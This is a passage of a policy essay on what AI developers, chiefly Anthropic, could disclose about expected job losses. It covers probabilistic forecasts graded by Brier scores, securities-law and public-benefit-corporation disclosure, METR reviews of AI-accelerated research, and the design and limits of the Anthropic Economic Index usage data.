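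Such a calculation requires a probability, and Amodei's "could" and "decent possibility" might mean 10 percent or 40 percent. In this example, a developer that put the probability at 10 percent would owe workers a warning and a conditional promise of relief. At 40 percent, it would also owe them a delay.

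## Publishing the forecast: what useful disclosure would contain

Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). That range is crude, but it is far more informative than "could." His forecasts of mass unemployment include no probability, although unemployment is much easier to measure and people can plan around it.

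### What a forecast has to specify

A usable forecast specifies a quantity that somebody already measures, the place it covers and the date by which the change is expected. "Unemployment" alone is too vague, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes six measures of it, and the broadest also counts people who recently gave up looking for work and part-timers who want full-time jobs. The place matters because developers sell their models worldwide, while nearly all the figures in this debate are American.

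The forecast also needs a numerical probability. In 1951, the office of CIA analyst Sherman Kent warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, he wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). Amodei's "decent possibility" of enduring job loss is open to at least as wide a range of interpretations.

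Any job-loss forecast combines a prediction about what models will be able to do with a prediction about how quickly employers will hand work over to them. Forecasters should state the two separately so that readers can tell afterwards which one was wrong. They should also state what they assume governments will do. If Congress responds to a forecast with a policy that keeps people in work, the warning has succeeded and should not be counted as a mistake. A forecast "under current law" avoids this problem because it predicts only what will happen if policy doesn't change.

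Readers need to see the evidence too, because job forecasts have a poor record. In the Anthropic paper that ranked occupations by exposure, Massenkoff and McCrory cite a well-known estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. Ten years later, most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate. The government's projections for each occupation usually got the direction right but added little to a straight-line extrapolation of past trends. A developer should therefore publish a simple extrapolation next to its forecast and explain why the two differ.

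Finally, the developer should commit to a schedule of updates and leave the old versions online. Amodei sounded calmer about jobs in May 2026 and more alarmed in June. If he had published numbers both times, the public could have seen how much his estimate had changed.

Anthropic already publishes some of these parts, though not together. The scenarios by Korinek and his colleagues include quantities, a country, a date and a mechanism, but no probabilities. McCrory's prediction that AI will not have noticeably raised unemployment by the summer of 2027 includes a date and a way to check it, but he did not say how large a rise would be noticeable or how confident he was.

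### The May 2025 forecast in usable form

The table shows how Amodei might have worded his original forecast so that others could check it. The probabilities and thresholds are invented.

| Element | Version that can be graded |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | The official US rate averages at least 10 percent over some three months in a row |
| Entry-level jobs | US payroll employment at ages 22 to 25, in the most exposed fifth of occupations, falls to half its May 2025 level |
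| Date | May 31, 2030 |
| Probability | 25 percent for unemployment, 15 percent for entry-level jobs |
| Assumed capabilities | By the end of 2027, models complete 80 percent of a named set of professional tasks without help |
| Assumed adoption | By the same date, half of large US employers let AI finish such tasks alone |
| Assumed policy | No major new federal law on automation or income support |
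| Evidence | Test results, data on customers' use, and a trend forecast for comparison |
| Updates | Every three months, with a reason for each change |

The assumptions become more useful if the developer also gives the probability of high unemployment if they hold and if they don't. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that models and employers will both reach the levels in the table, and puts the probability of 10 percent unemployment at 35 percent if they do and 15 percent if they don't. The overall probability is then 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 15, or 25 percent. An economist who expects slower adoption can see that she disagrees with the 50 percent figure and substitute her own. If she thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the assumptions will hold, her overall probability is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 15, or 19 percent.

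The 15 percent is close to the historical rate. Since the monthly series began in 1948, the three-month average has reached 10 percent twice, in the recession of 1982–83 and in the pandemic in 2020. About one in seven five-year periods has included one of these episodes. A recession could therefore make the forecast come true even if AI had no effect. To claim that AI was the cause, the developer would have to add a comparison, for example that unemployment will rise at least three points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

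Updates matter even when nothing dramatic happens. If the risk were spread evenly over the five years, a 25 percent forecast from May 2025 would have shrunk to about 18 percent by the end of November 2026, because 18 months had passed without the predicted losses. A developer that still said 25 percent would have to explain that it expected the losses to come late in the period. Amodei may well believe that, but readers can't tell from his use of "could".

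### How to grade a forecast

The standard way to grade a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The formula is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Forecast probability | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
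|---|---|---|
| 14% (the historical rate) | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Suppose unemployment stays below 10 percent. A forecaster who gave a 30 percent chance of it reaching 10 percent scores 0.09, which is fairly good, and one who gave an 80 percent chance scores 0.64, which is very bad. "AI could raise unemployment to 10 percent" is compatible with either probability, so it can't be scored. The speaker can later claim to have meant 30 percent if unemployment stays below 10 percent, for a score of 0.09, or 80 percent if it doesn't, for a score of 0.04.

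The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and announces p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero only when p equals q, so she gets the best (lowest) expected score by announcing what she believes. If she believes the probability is 30 percent, her expected score is 0.21 if she says 30, 0.25 if she plays the risk down to 10, and 0.46 if she exaggerates it to 80. A forecaster who wants publicity more than accuracy may still exaggerate, but the exaggeration will show in her record.

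One result proves very little, since an event with a 30 percent probability still happens three times in ten. The developer should forecast many outcomes, such as employment in each of fifty occupations at the end of each year, so that readers can compare its average score with that of the trend forecast. A single recession or new model could affect all fifty occupations, so the forecasts would not be independent tests, but they would still provide far more evidence by 2028 than one forecast that ends in 2030.

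### What securities law makes a developer tell investors

Developers can publish forecasts voluntarily, but a company that sells shares to the public must describe its risks and can be sued if it misleads buyers. US companies file a Form S-1 before their first public offering, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the filing's risk factors section had 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

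Job displacement is among those risks. However, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) points out that the filing presents it, like the other harms, as a possible cost to Anthropic. ABC News, in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), quotes a passage where the company describes scenarios that "could adversely affect our reputation and brand", as well as its finances and results. On this approach, job losses matter to the extent that they lead to boycotts, lawsuits or new taxes.

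Anthropic also writes more firmly about AI's economic power than about who might lose from it. The company believes that AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater impact than industrialization or electricity had. In a passage that Nolan quotes, it says AI has "the potential to concentrate power and wealth" in ways that could damage society. Neither statement includes a date or a number, so although a transformation on that scale would surely change a great many jobs, a reader can't work out how many would disappear.

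This one-sidedness follows from the purpose of the rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment in them risky. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court added that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size.

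Suppose customers use a developer's model to eliminate jobs, and the people who held them lose $10 billion. The developer's shareholders gain from the sales and bear none of that loss. The developer sees a 5 percent chance that Congress will respond with a tax that costs it $1 billion, so the shareholders' expected loss from the tax is $50 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a risk of that size was too small to mention.

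Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of a security sue if its prospectus misstates a material fact, or omits one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but that defense isn't available to the company itself.

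The offering price limits what buyers can recover. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50 on November 19, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Someone who bought at the opening price and sued when the shares were worth $50 could claim at most $33 a share, the difference between $83 and $50. An accountant who lost her job to Claude and owned no shares could claim nothing under the Act, even if the prospectus had misled readers about accountants in particular.

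In 1995, Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, which protects listed companies from private lawsuits over projections that turn out wrong. A company is protected if it labels the projection as forward-looking and explains specifically what could change the result, or if investors can't prove that it knew the projection was false. But the safe harbor excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic could not rely on it for its S-1.

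Court rulings also give companies some protection for their forecasts. Many judges hold that specific warnings can stop a projection from misleading a reasonable investor. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. Anthropic introduces its claim about transforming the economy with "We believe", which marks it as an opinion.

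A careful lawyer will respond to all this by listing every imaginable harm and removing the numbers. A commentary on the website The State of AI, published before the S-1 became public, described Anthropic's dilemma over disclosing catastrophic risk. A disclosure as blunt as its staff's public statements would give opponents a document to use against the company, while a milder one would conflict with those statements. Anthropic evidently saw the danger. Chakravorti notes that it warned investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Companies have a reason to be less candid whenever a warning can create liability, and securities law adds to that problem.

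Mills calls the paperwork "unusually candid". Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and its risks, thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. The list of harms is remarkable, but the company avoids committing to how likely they are. On extinction, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the organization, without saying in that sentence whether it shares them. An investor would learn more from Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent.

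The law does limit when a company can say that something "could" happen. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as a hypothetical risk when the company allegedly knew it had already happened. By the same reasoning, a developer that knew its customers were already replacing staff on a large scale, and that this was hurting its business, might mislead investors by writing that displacement "could" occur. But again, the right to sue would belong to the investors.

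Now that Anthropic's shares are trading, the safe harbor can cover its annual and quarterly reports, so the company can publish numerical projections there with much less legal risk than before. A forecast of national unemployment probably qualifies most easily as an assumption behind a sales projection. A company that expects AI to take over a large share of office work presumably makes such an assumption when it decides how much computing power to buy.

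### The public-benefit statement and the Public Risk Statement

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives it a reason to report to more people than its investors. According to the cover of its S-1, the company must weigh shareholders' returns, "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A paralegal whose firm replaced her with Claude would seem to be materially affected, although courts have had few chances to define the term.

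Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires public benefit corporations to give stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board can choose standards that are easy to meet. Unless the company's charter or bylaws require more, nobody outside the company has to check the statement, and the public has no right to see it.

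Enforcement is also weak. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing requirement, and they need 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to other people merely because the company's conduct affects them. The board must consider the paralegal's interests, but she can't sue it for ignoring them.

According to Chakravorti, Anthropic's disclosures under this law describe effort rather than results. A job-loss forecast would help fix that. The board could adopt a standard that the company will publish a numerical forecast every year, and the next statement would have to report whether it did and how accurate the forecast was. This would require no new legislation, but it would cover only developers that are public benefit corporations, which include OpenAI's operating company but not Google, Microsoft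 or Meta.

Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes a separate document, called a Public Risk Statement, on the harm a company's products could do to people other than its shareholders. The prospectus already describes AI's risks to shareholders. He would draw on a register of AI harms that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Its 103 entries are ranked by severity and record who was harmed and whether a remedy exists. The cases include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI.

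Chakravorti's proposal starts with workers. The company would have to report who checks the AI's output and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and the loss of skills not at all. He also argues that investors should care, because productivity gains look larger than they are when nobody counts the cost of checking.

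A register like this records past harms well, and its entries describe identifiable people instead of averages. But the workers' item covers the quality of supervision in jobs that still exist. A student choosing a degree needs to know how many jobs there will be in four years, so the statement would also have to include forecasts. It would also need someone to enforce it, because Chakravorti suggests it as a way for Anthropic to honor its charter, and a company that dislikes the idea can decline.

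### What developers hold back

A developer could most usefully disclose what its unreleased models can do, but that is also what it most wants to keep from rivals. The published assessments of how AI speeds up AI research show how much a developer may withhold. This speedup bears directly on jobs because, as McCrory concedes, his reassuring findings may not hold once AI automates research.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers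 move faster.

A doubled pace could make a job-loss forecast out of date. Models that a forecaster expected to need four more years to do a certain kind of office work might need only two. But the estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result, and many jobs consist largely of working out what the task is. Readers would have wanted to see the evidence to judge how far the result extends to such jobs.

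Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing methods for faster progress could shorten the time everyone has to adjust. But a labor ministry only needs to know how soon models will probably be able to do the work of, say, an insurance clerk, and how confident the developer is in that estimate. A company can disclose both without revealing how it trains its models.

Anthropic has already disclosed one conclusion of this kind. When it amended its S-1 on November 10, it announced that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing "what we expect from future models" more than what it had observed. It evidently makes forecasts about its future models and can tell the public what follows from those forecasts, so it could do the same for employment.

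METR's earlier reviews suggest how someone could check such an estimate without publishing the secrets behind it. METR received a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that included five passages withheld from the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists a nonpublic supplement, which included an internal review, some results of monitoring for acceleration and the questions from a staff survey. METR (2026) judged that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

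METR has also found a simple way to tell readers whether redactions matter. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Labor economists could do the same for a job-loss forecast by reading the confidential evidence and saying whether it supported the published probability and whether the missing parts would change a reader's mind. The public would then be trusting the economists as well as the developer.

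An outside reviewer can also notice when a public document is behind what the company knows internally. In a separate review in November, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Nobody outside the company could have established that without access to internal data.

### The ExxonMobil precedent

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) is the best-known comparison of a company's forecasts with its public statements. It compares every known projection that the oil company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections proved accurate. On average, the scientists expected warming of 0.20 degrees Celsius per decade, about the same as independent researchers.

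ExxonMobil's executives meanwhile told the public that such projections were unreliable, and around 2000 its chief executive dismissed them as the product of unproven models or "sheer speculation". The company has denied misleading people, and its scientists had published some of the projections in journals. The comparison is still damaging because the internal projections gave temperatures and dates, which let the researchers check their accuracy, and the public statements clearly contradicted them.

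To apply the same test to AI developers, researchers would need records to compare internal estimates of job loss with what executives tell workers, investors and legislators. A developer could deposit each dated forecast with an outside body, sealed for perhaps three years, so that researchers wouldn't have to wait decades for documents to emerge from archives and lawsuits. The forecast would also reveal little to competitors by the time it was opened.

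A court case against ExxonMobil shows why lawsuits over what companies tell investors are a poor substitute for public disclosure. New York's attorney general accused the company of telling investors it assumed one future cost for carbon emissions while using lower figures internally. In 2019 a judge ruled that the state had not proved that anyone was misled. He called the dispute "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", so he did not rule on how the emissions affected everyone else.

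ExxonMobil publicly played down a danger that its own scientists had projected accurately, but no evidence has emerged that any AI developer privately holds a job-loss forecast at odds with its public ones. Amodei's public forecast is more alarming than most of what his company's economists have published, so a hidden internal forecast, if there is one, might be milder. Hiding a milder forecast would also mislead the public and could harm workers, as false comfort can.

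Job loss is also harder to predict than warming. ExxonMobil's scientists could use well-understood physics and check their projections against one global temperature record, whereas the number of jobs depends on what employers, customers and governments decide. A wrong job-loss forecast is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. But governments had their own climate scientists, whose projections were as good as the company's. Governments have no comparable way to find out what an unreleased AI model can do, which makes a developer's silence more harmful than ExxonMobil's was.

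## Sharing data on how AI is used at work

Developers also know which tasks people already hand over to AI, which governments can't easily find out. Anthropic has published statistics on this since February 2025 in the Anthropic Economic Index, a usage index, meaning a recurring report by a developer on what work people do with its models. Such an index could warn workers earlier than unemployment figures do, because employers usually have to start using AI for a task before they can do without the person who performed it.

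### How Anthropic turns conversations into statistics

Anthropic (2026) began its January 2026 edition by randomly sampling one million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and one million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from November 13 to 20, 2025. The chats came from people on free or individual paid plans. Each API record was a single prompt with its response, because the data doesn't link a request to earlier ones.

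Anthropic's researchers study these conversations with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed list of questions, such as what task the user is working on. The tool groups similar answers, writes a short description of each group and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that researchers see only the descriptions and the counts, not the conversations.

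The next step connects conversations to occupations. Yin and Ogut (2026) explain in *Who Uses AI?* that the software assigns each conversation to the O*NET task whose description is closest in meaning. If a bookkeeper pastes in a month's invoices and asks Claude to sort them by supplier, the software would probably match her request to a bookkeeping task.

Claude also labels how she worked. If she takes the finished list and leaves, the exchange is "directive", which Anthropic counts as automation. A "feedback loop", in which Claude does the task and the user only tells it what to fix, also counts as automation. If she and Claude work out the categories together, the label is "task iteration", which counts as augmentation. Asking Claude to explain something or check finished work also counts as augmentation. About 3 percent of chats fit none of these labels.

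Finally, Anthropic adds up the results by task, occupation, country and US state, and releases the tables under an open license so anyone can download and reanalyze them. The bookkeeper is counted once in several totals, but the tables include neither her name nor her employer's.

### What each edition added

Anthropic has expanded the Index with almost every edition.

| Edition | Period studied | What was new | Example of a result |
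|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Around the turn of 2025 | Matching of chats to O*NET tasks | 4% of jobs had AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks |
| March 2025 | Early 2025 | Automation and augmentation for each task | Computing tasks peaked at 40% of chats |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | Countries, US states and business API traffic | Directive chats rose to 39%, from 27% in January |
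| January 2026 | November 2025 | Five "primitives" | 46% of chats were for work |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | Comparison of new and experienced users | The ten most common tasks made up 19% of chats, down from 24% |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026 | Daily and hourly data, types of output, a linked survey | Personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to almost 50% on weekends |

In the first edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic found that in about 36 percent of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks showed some AI use. The figure had risen to 49 percent by the January 2026 edition and hardly changed in the next one. The later figure is cumulative, so it can't fall if people stop using Claude for a task.

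The Index also provides evidence on a forecast Amodei made in May 2025, that companies would shift from augmentation toward automation within a couple of years. On Claude.ai, augmentation led automation by 56 to 41 percent in January 2025. Automation was slightly ahead by August, 49 to 47, but augmentation led again in November, 52 to 45. Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation's share rose slightly further in February 2026.

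These figures don't show that Amodei was wrong. Between August and November, Anthropic replaced the model that assigns the labels, which may explain part of the reversal, though Anthropic considers the effects modest. Coding work has also been moving from chat to the API, where about three quarters of the November records were automated. When programmers move their most automated work out of chat, the remaining chats look more collaborative even if nobody delegates less. The API figures are also hard to interpret. The automated share fell sharply in February, as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which splits a job into many small requests, came to produce much of the traffic.

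Readers also can't calculate an overall automation rate from the two channels, because Anthropic draws a million records from each regardless of its size. With 45 percent automation in chat and 75 percent in the API, the overall rate would be 60 percent if the channels were equally large and 69 percent if the API were four times as large as chat. Publishing the channels' relative sizes would help settle whether automation is rising overall.

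The January primitives are simple measures that describe each conversation more fully. Claude estimates how complex the task is, what skills it requires, whether it is for work, coursework or personal use, how many decisions the user leaves to the AI, and whether the AI succeeded. Claude estimated that the average chat request would take a person 3.1 hours alone and about 15 minutes with its help. It judged 67 percent of chats and 49 percent of API records successful. The success rate matters for displacement because somebody has to catch the model's mistakes, as McCrory pointed out.

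Until June 2026, each edition relied on short samples, so an unusual week could distort the results. For example, coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of chats between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. For the June edition, Anthropic began sampling every day, and the new data track real events closely. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, questions about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sudden change in how people use AI for office work should therefore show up quickly.

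Anthropic also launched a survey in April and linked the answers of about 9,700 users to their use of Claude. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and 38 percent of that group gave AI as a reason. More than a third of respondents put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60 percent. However, about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, which employ 4 percent of US workers. The survey also missed many people who had already been displaced, because Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the weeks it studied.

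In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard for the Index still listed June 26 as its last update. The company had published other studies of AI and work since then, but nothing obliges it to update the Index on a schedule.

### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Google publish

OpenAI and Microsoft have also studied their users' conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70 percent of messages from consumer accounts had nothing to do with work. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used 200,000 conversations with Copilot to estimate how well AI can perform the activities that make up each occupation. They separated what the user wanted to achieve from what the AI did. When someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the user is attempting a technician's task, while the AI is doing a trainer's task.

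Yin and Ogut name Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot as platforms whose conversations economists use to measure exposure. They don't mention Google's Gemini, but their list covers data used in research, not everything that companies release.

The three companies' results are hard to combine. They cover different periods and types of account, and each company sorts conversations into its own categories. When a user moves from ChatGPT to Claude, Claude's data show growth and ChatGPT's show decline, even though total AI use hasn't changed.

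### From usage to observed exposure

Anthropic's economists base their labor-market findings on a measure they call observed exposure, which they build using the Index. Massenkoff and McCrory started from a 2023 rating of O*NET tasks by Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. This rating describes what is possible in theory. Authorizing drug refills scores 1, for instance, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not observed Claude doing it.

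They therefore count a task as covered only if AI could do it in theory and enough work-related use appears in Anthropic's data. Fully automated use gets a weight of 1, and augmentative use gets 0.5. They then average the weights across the job's tasks, counting each task in proportion to the time it takes. The table applies this method to an invented insurance clerk.

| Task | Share of working time | Use of Claude | Weight | Contribution |
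|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claims | 50% | Automated | 1 | 0.50 |
| Writing to customers | 30% | Augmentative | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Inspecting damaged property | 20% | None observed | 0 | 0 |
| Whole job | 100% | | | 0.65 |

The clerk's observed exposure is 65 percent. A task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most clerks still do it by hand. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of clerks' work AI does, and it isn't a forecast of how many will lose their jobs.

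The half weight for augmentation is a judgment call. The clerk's exposure would be 50 percent if augmentation counted for nothing and 80 percent if it counted fully. Massenkoff and McCrory found that such choices barely change the ranking of occupations, so the measure works for their purpose, which is to compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones. It would be less suitable for a law that offered help to every occupation above 60 percent, because the clerk's eligibility would depend on the researchers' choice of weight.

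Observed exposure is highest for computer programmers, at 74.5 percent according to The Decoder. Customer service representatives score 70.1 percent and data entry workers 67.1 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no observed exposure. In computing and mathematical occupations as a whole, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 percent. A government could track how quickly this gap closes in each occupation and prepare help for workers where it is closing fastest.

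Some evidence suggests that the measure captures more than theoretical capability does. For every 10-point increase in observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less growth in an occupation through 2034. The theoretical rating alone doesn't correlate with the projections. But the comparison only tests whether the measure agrees with government forecasts, so it doesn't show that exposed jobs will disappear.

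### The users of one model are not the workforce

Observed exposure depends heavily on who uses Claude. Yin and Ogut report that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of Claude chats and 52 percent of its business use, but 3.4 percent of US employment. Food preparation accounts for 8.8 percent of employment and 0.7 percent of conversations. An occupation can therefore look safe because its members don't use Claude, even if AI could do their work.

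Yin and Ogut tested how much this matters by rebuilding observed exposure from different editions of the Claude data, and from Copilot data, and comparing each version with the same employment records. With the earliest Claude chat data, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure went with a fall of 0.12 percentage points in employment after 2022. With the latest chat data, the fall was 0.22 points. When they replaced the chat data with API data from the same edition, higher exposure went with a rise in employment instead. The workers and the statistical method were the same each time, so the differences came only from the choice of usage data.

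They then corrected for the mix of occupations on each platform. They divided each occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment, which gives about 9.4 for computing and 0.08 for food preparation. They then divided the occupation's exposure score by that ratio. This shrank the estimated effect on employment by 93 percent for Claude, leaving it statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, the estimate shrank by 42 percent and remained statistically significant.

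The correction is limited because programmers who use Claude may do different tasks from programmers who don't, and no current data set shows how large that difference is. Anthropic can't solve the problem by sampling more conversations, because they would come from the same users. Yin and Ogut estimate that if a government used the uncorrected ranking to distribute a $10 billion retraining fund, 39 percent of the money would go to occupations that the corrected ranking doesn't identify as exposed.

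Some of Anthropic's own customers are missing from the data too. The January chat sample left out plans for teams and large companies, where much office work presumably takes place. The API sample covered only traffic that came directly to Anthropic, so it left out businesses that use Claude through another company's cloud service.

### Job losses that leave no trace in usage data

Suppose an insurer with 40 clerks connects Claude to its claims system. Anthropic would see the same rise in automated claims processing whether the insurer laid off 20 clerks, moved them to other work, or kept all 40 and handled twice as many claims. The effect on jobs depends on which of these the insurer chooses, and the usage data don't record that.

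Employers may respond to AI most often by hiring fewer people. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude, and interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Records of conversations with an AI model don't show the jobs that employers decide not to advertise. The 58 businesses aren't a random sample of employers, and some managers may have been reluctant to discuss layoffs with an AI company. Still, the interviews fit the payroll evidence of weaker employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

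Usage data can also hide who has stopped doing a task. A translator who uses Claude every day appears in the Index. If her clients drop her and ask Claude to translate their documents, their requests still match a translator's task in O*NET, so the Index would show translation work with AI even though no translator is involved. Anthropic's survey offers some indication of how common such mismatches are. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but only 4 percent of sessions involved management tasks, so managers evidently use Claude for many tasks that O*NET assigns to other occupations. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data measure augmentation among current users better than they measure worker replacement.

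### Errors by the model that sorts the conversations

Claude supplies most of the labels in the Index, including the label for whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic tested the January labels against a human researcher's judgments on a small set of chats that users had submitted with feedback. For API records, it used internal and artificial examples. Neither set was fully representative of real traffic. Anthropic concluded that the labels were "directionally accurate" and warned against treating any of them as exact.

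Some labels are easier to verify than others. Anthropic's *Claude Code expertise* checked a model's labels against automatic records of whether a programming session had changed any code. More than 90 percent of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code had done so. No automatic record shows whether a legal memo was good or how long a person would have needed to write it.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compared a model's time estimates with 34 estimates by METR staff. On average, the model came within a factor of two to three of the human figure, so a task it put at three hours might take one hour or nine. Random errors of this size would largely cancel out over a million conversations, but a consistent tendency to overestimate would not.

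The wording of a question can also cause errors. Anthropic warns that Claude will answer a question for every conversation, even those with no relevant information. If asked about each user's attitude to running, it might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still. A question such as "Is the AI replacing a worker here?" would invite the same kind of guess, because conversations seldom show who used to do the task.

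### What outside researchers need

The most valuable addition would be data that link each employer's use of AI to its payroll. Economists now have the two kinds of data only separately. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford, uses payroll records to show whom employers hire, but infers exposure to AI from workers' occupations. The August 2026 version reports that the patterns weaken after controlling for education and that some of the gaps began to open before generative AI. The patterns are also stronger in the payroll sample than in national surveys. The paper describes its findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

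Linked data would allow a more direct test. Suppose 200 accounting firms each hire ten juniors a year. Half of them then adopt AI heavily and hire only six each, while the others hire nine. The heavy users each hire four fewer juniors than before, but one of those four probably reflects general conditions, since the other firms also hire one fewer. AI would then account for the other three, or 300 jobs a year across the 100 firms, none of which would appear as a layoff. The comparison could still mislead if the firms that adopted AI were already planning to cut costs.

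Anthropic has made this kind of link within its own company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026, AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. While agents' hours grew, junior positions became a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. Employees also wrote more code and processed more contracts per person. An AI company is not a typical employer, but the study shows how much more researchers can learn when usage and hiring records are in the same place.

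Researchers also need common definitions. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) defines an occupation's "exposure" as its share of all Claude queries, rather than a share of its own tasks. By this definition, a small occupation could have nearly all its tasks automated and still have very low exposure, because it generates few queries. Both definitions are reasonable, but a legislator who compared figures based on the two could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

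Independent access matters because the developer otherwise decides which questions to ask. In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Under the terms described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, the groups could publish findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic could review their work only to protect privacy and confidential information, prevent misuse and correct errors. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations, while Claude assisted.

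The pilot was a step toward independent research, but it could not answer the main questions about jobs. It included no data from API customers or from team and enterprise plans. The researchers received grouped results and never saw the conversations, so they could not easily detect mistakes in the groups. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected bad wording had produced misleading groups. The company also chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis and made the final decision on what to share. It found the process slow and expensive, and it has not yet decided how far it can expand the program.

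### Privacy and trade secrets

People tell AI models about their illnesses, debts and legal problems, so a careless release could do serious harm. Removing names isn't enough, because summary statistics can still reveal facts about individual conversations. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70 percent show low frustration and 29 percent medium. Even if the company withheld the figure for high frustration, a reader could work out that the remaining conversation belonged in that category. With more sensitive subjects and smaller groups, a reader might be able to identify the person.

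Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the pilot data before publication. In two weeks, they could not identify any user, though they did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. This suggests that developers can publish statistics on millions of conversations fairly safely. The result is weaker evidence that they can safely publish data organized by employer, which would be much easier to trace. For example, if a town has only one hospital, a table of AI use by town and industry would show how that hospital uses AI.

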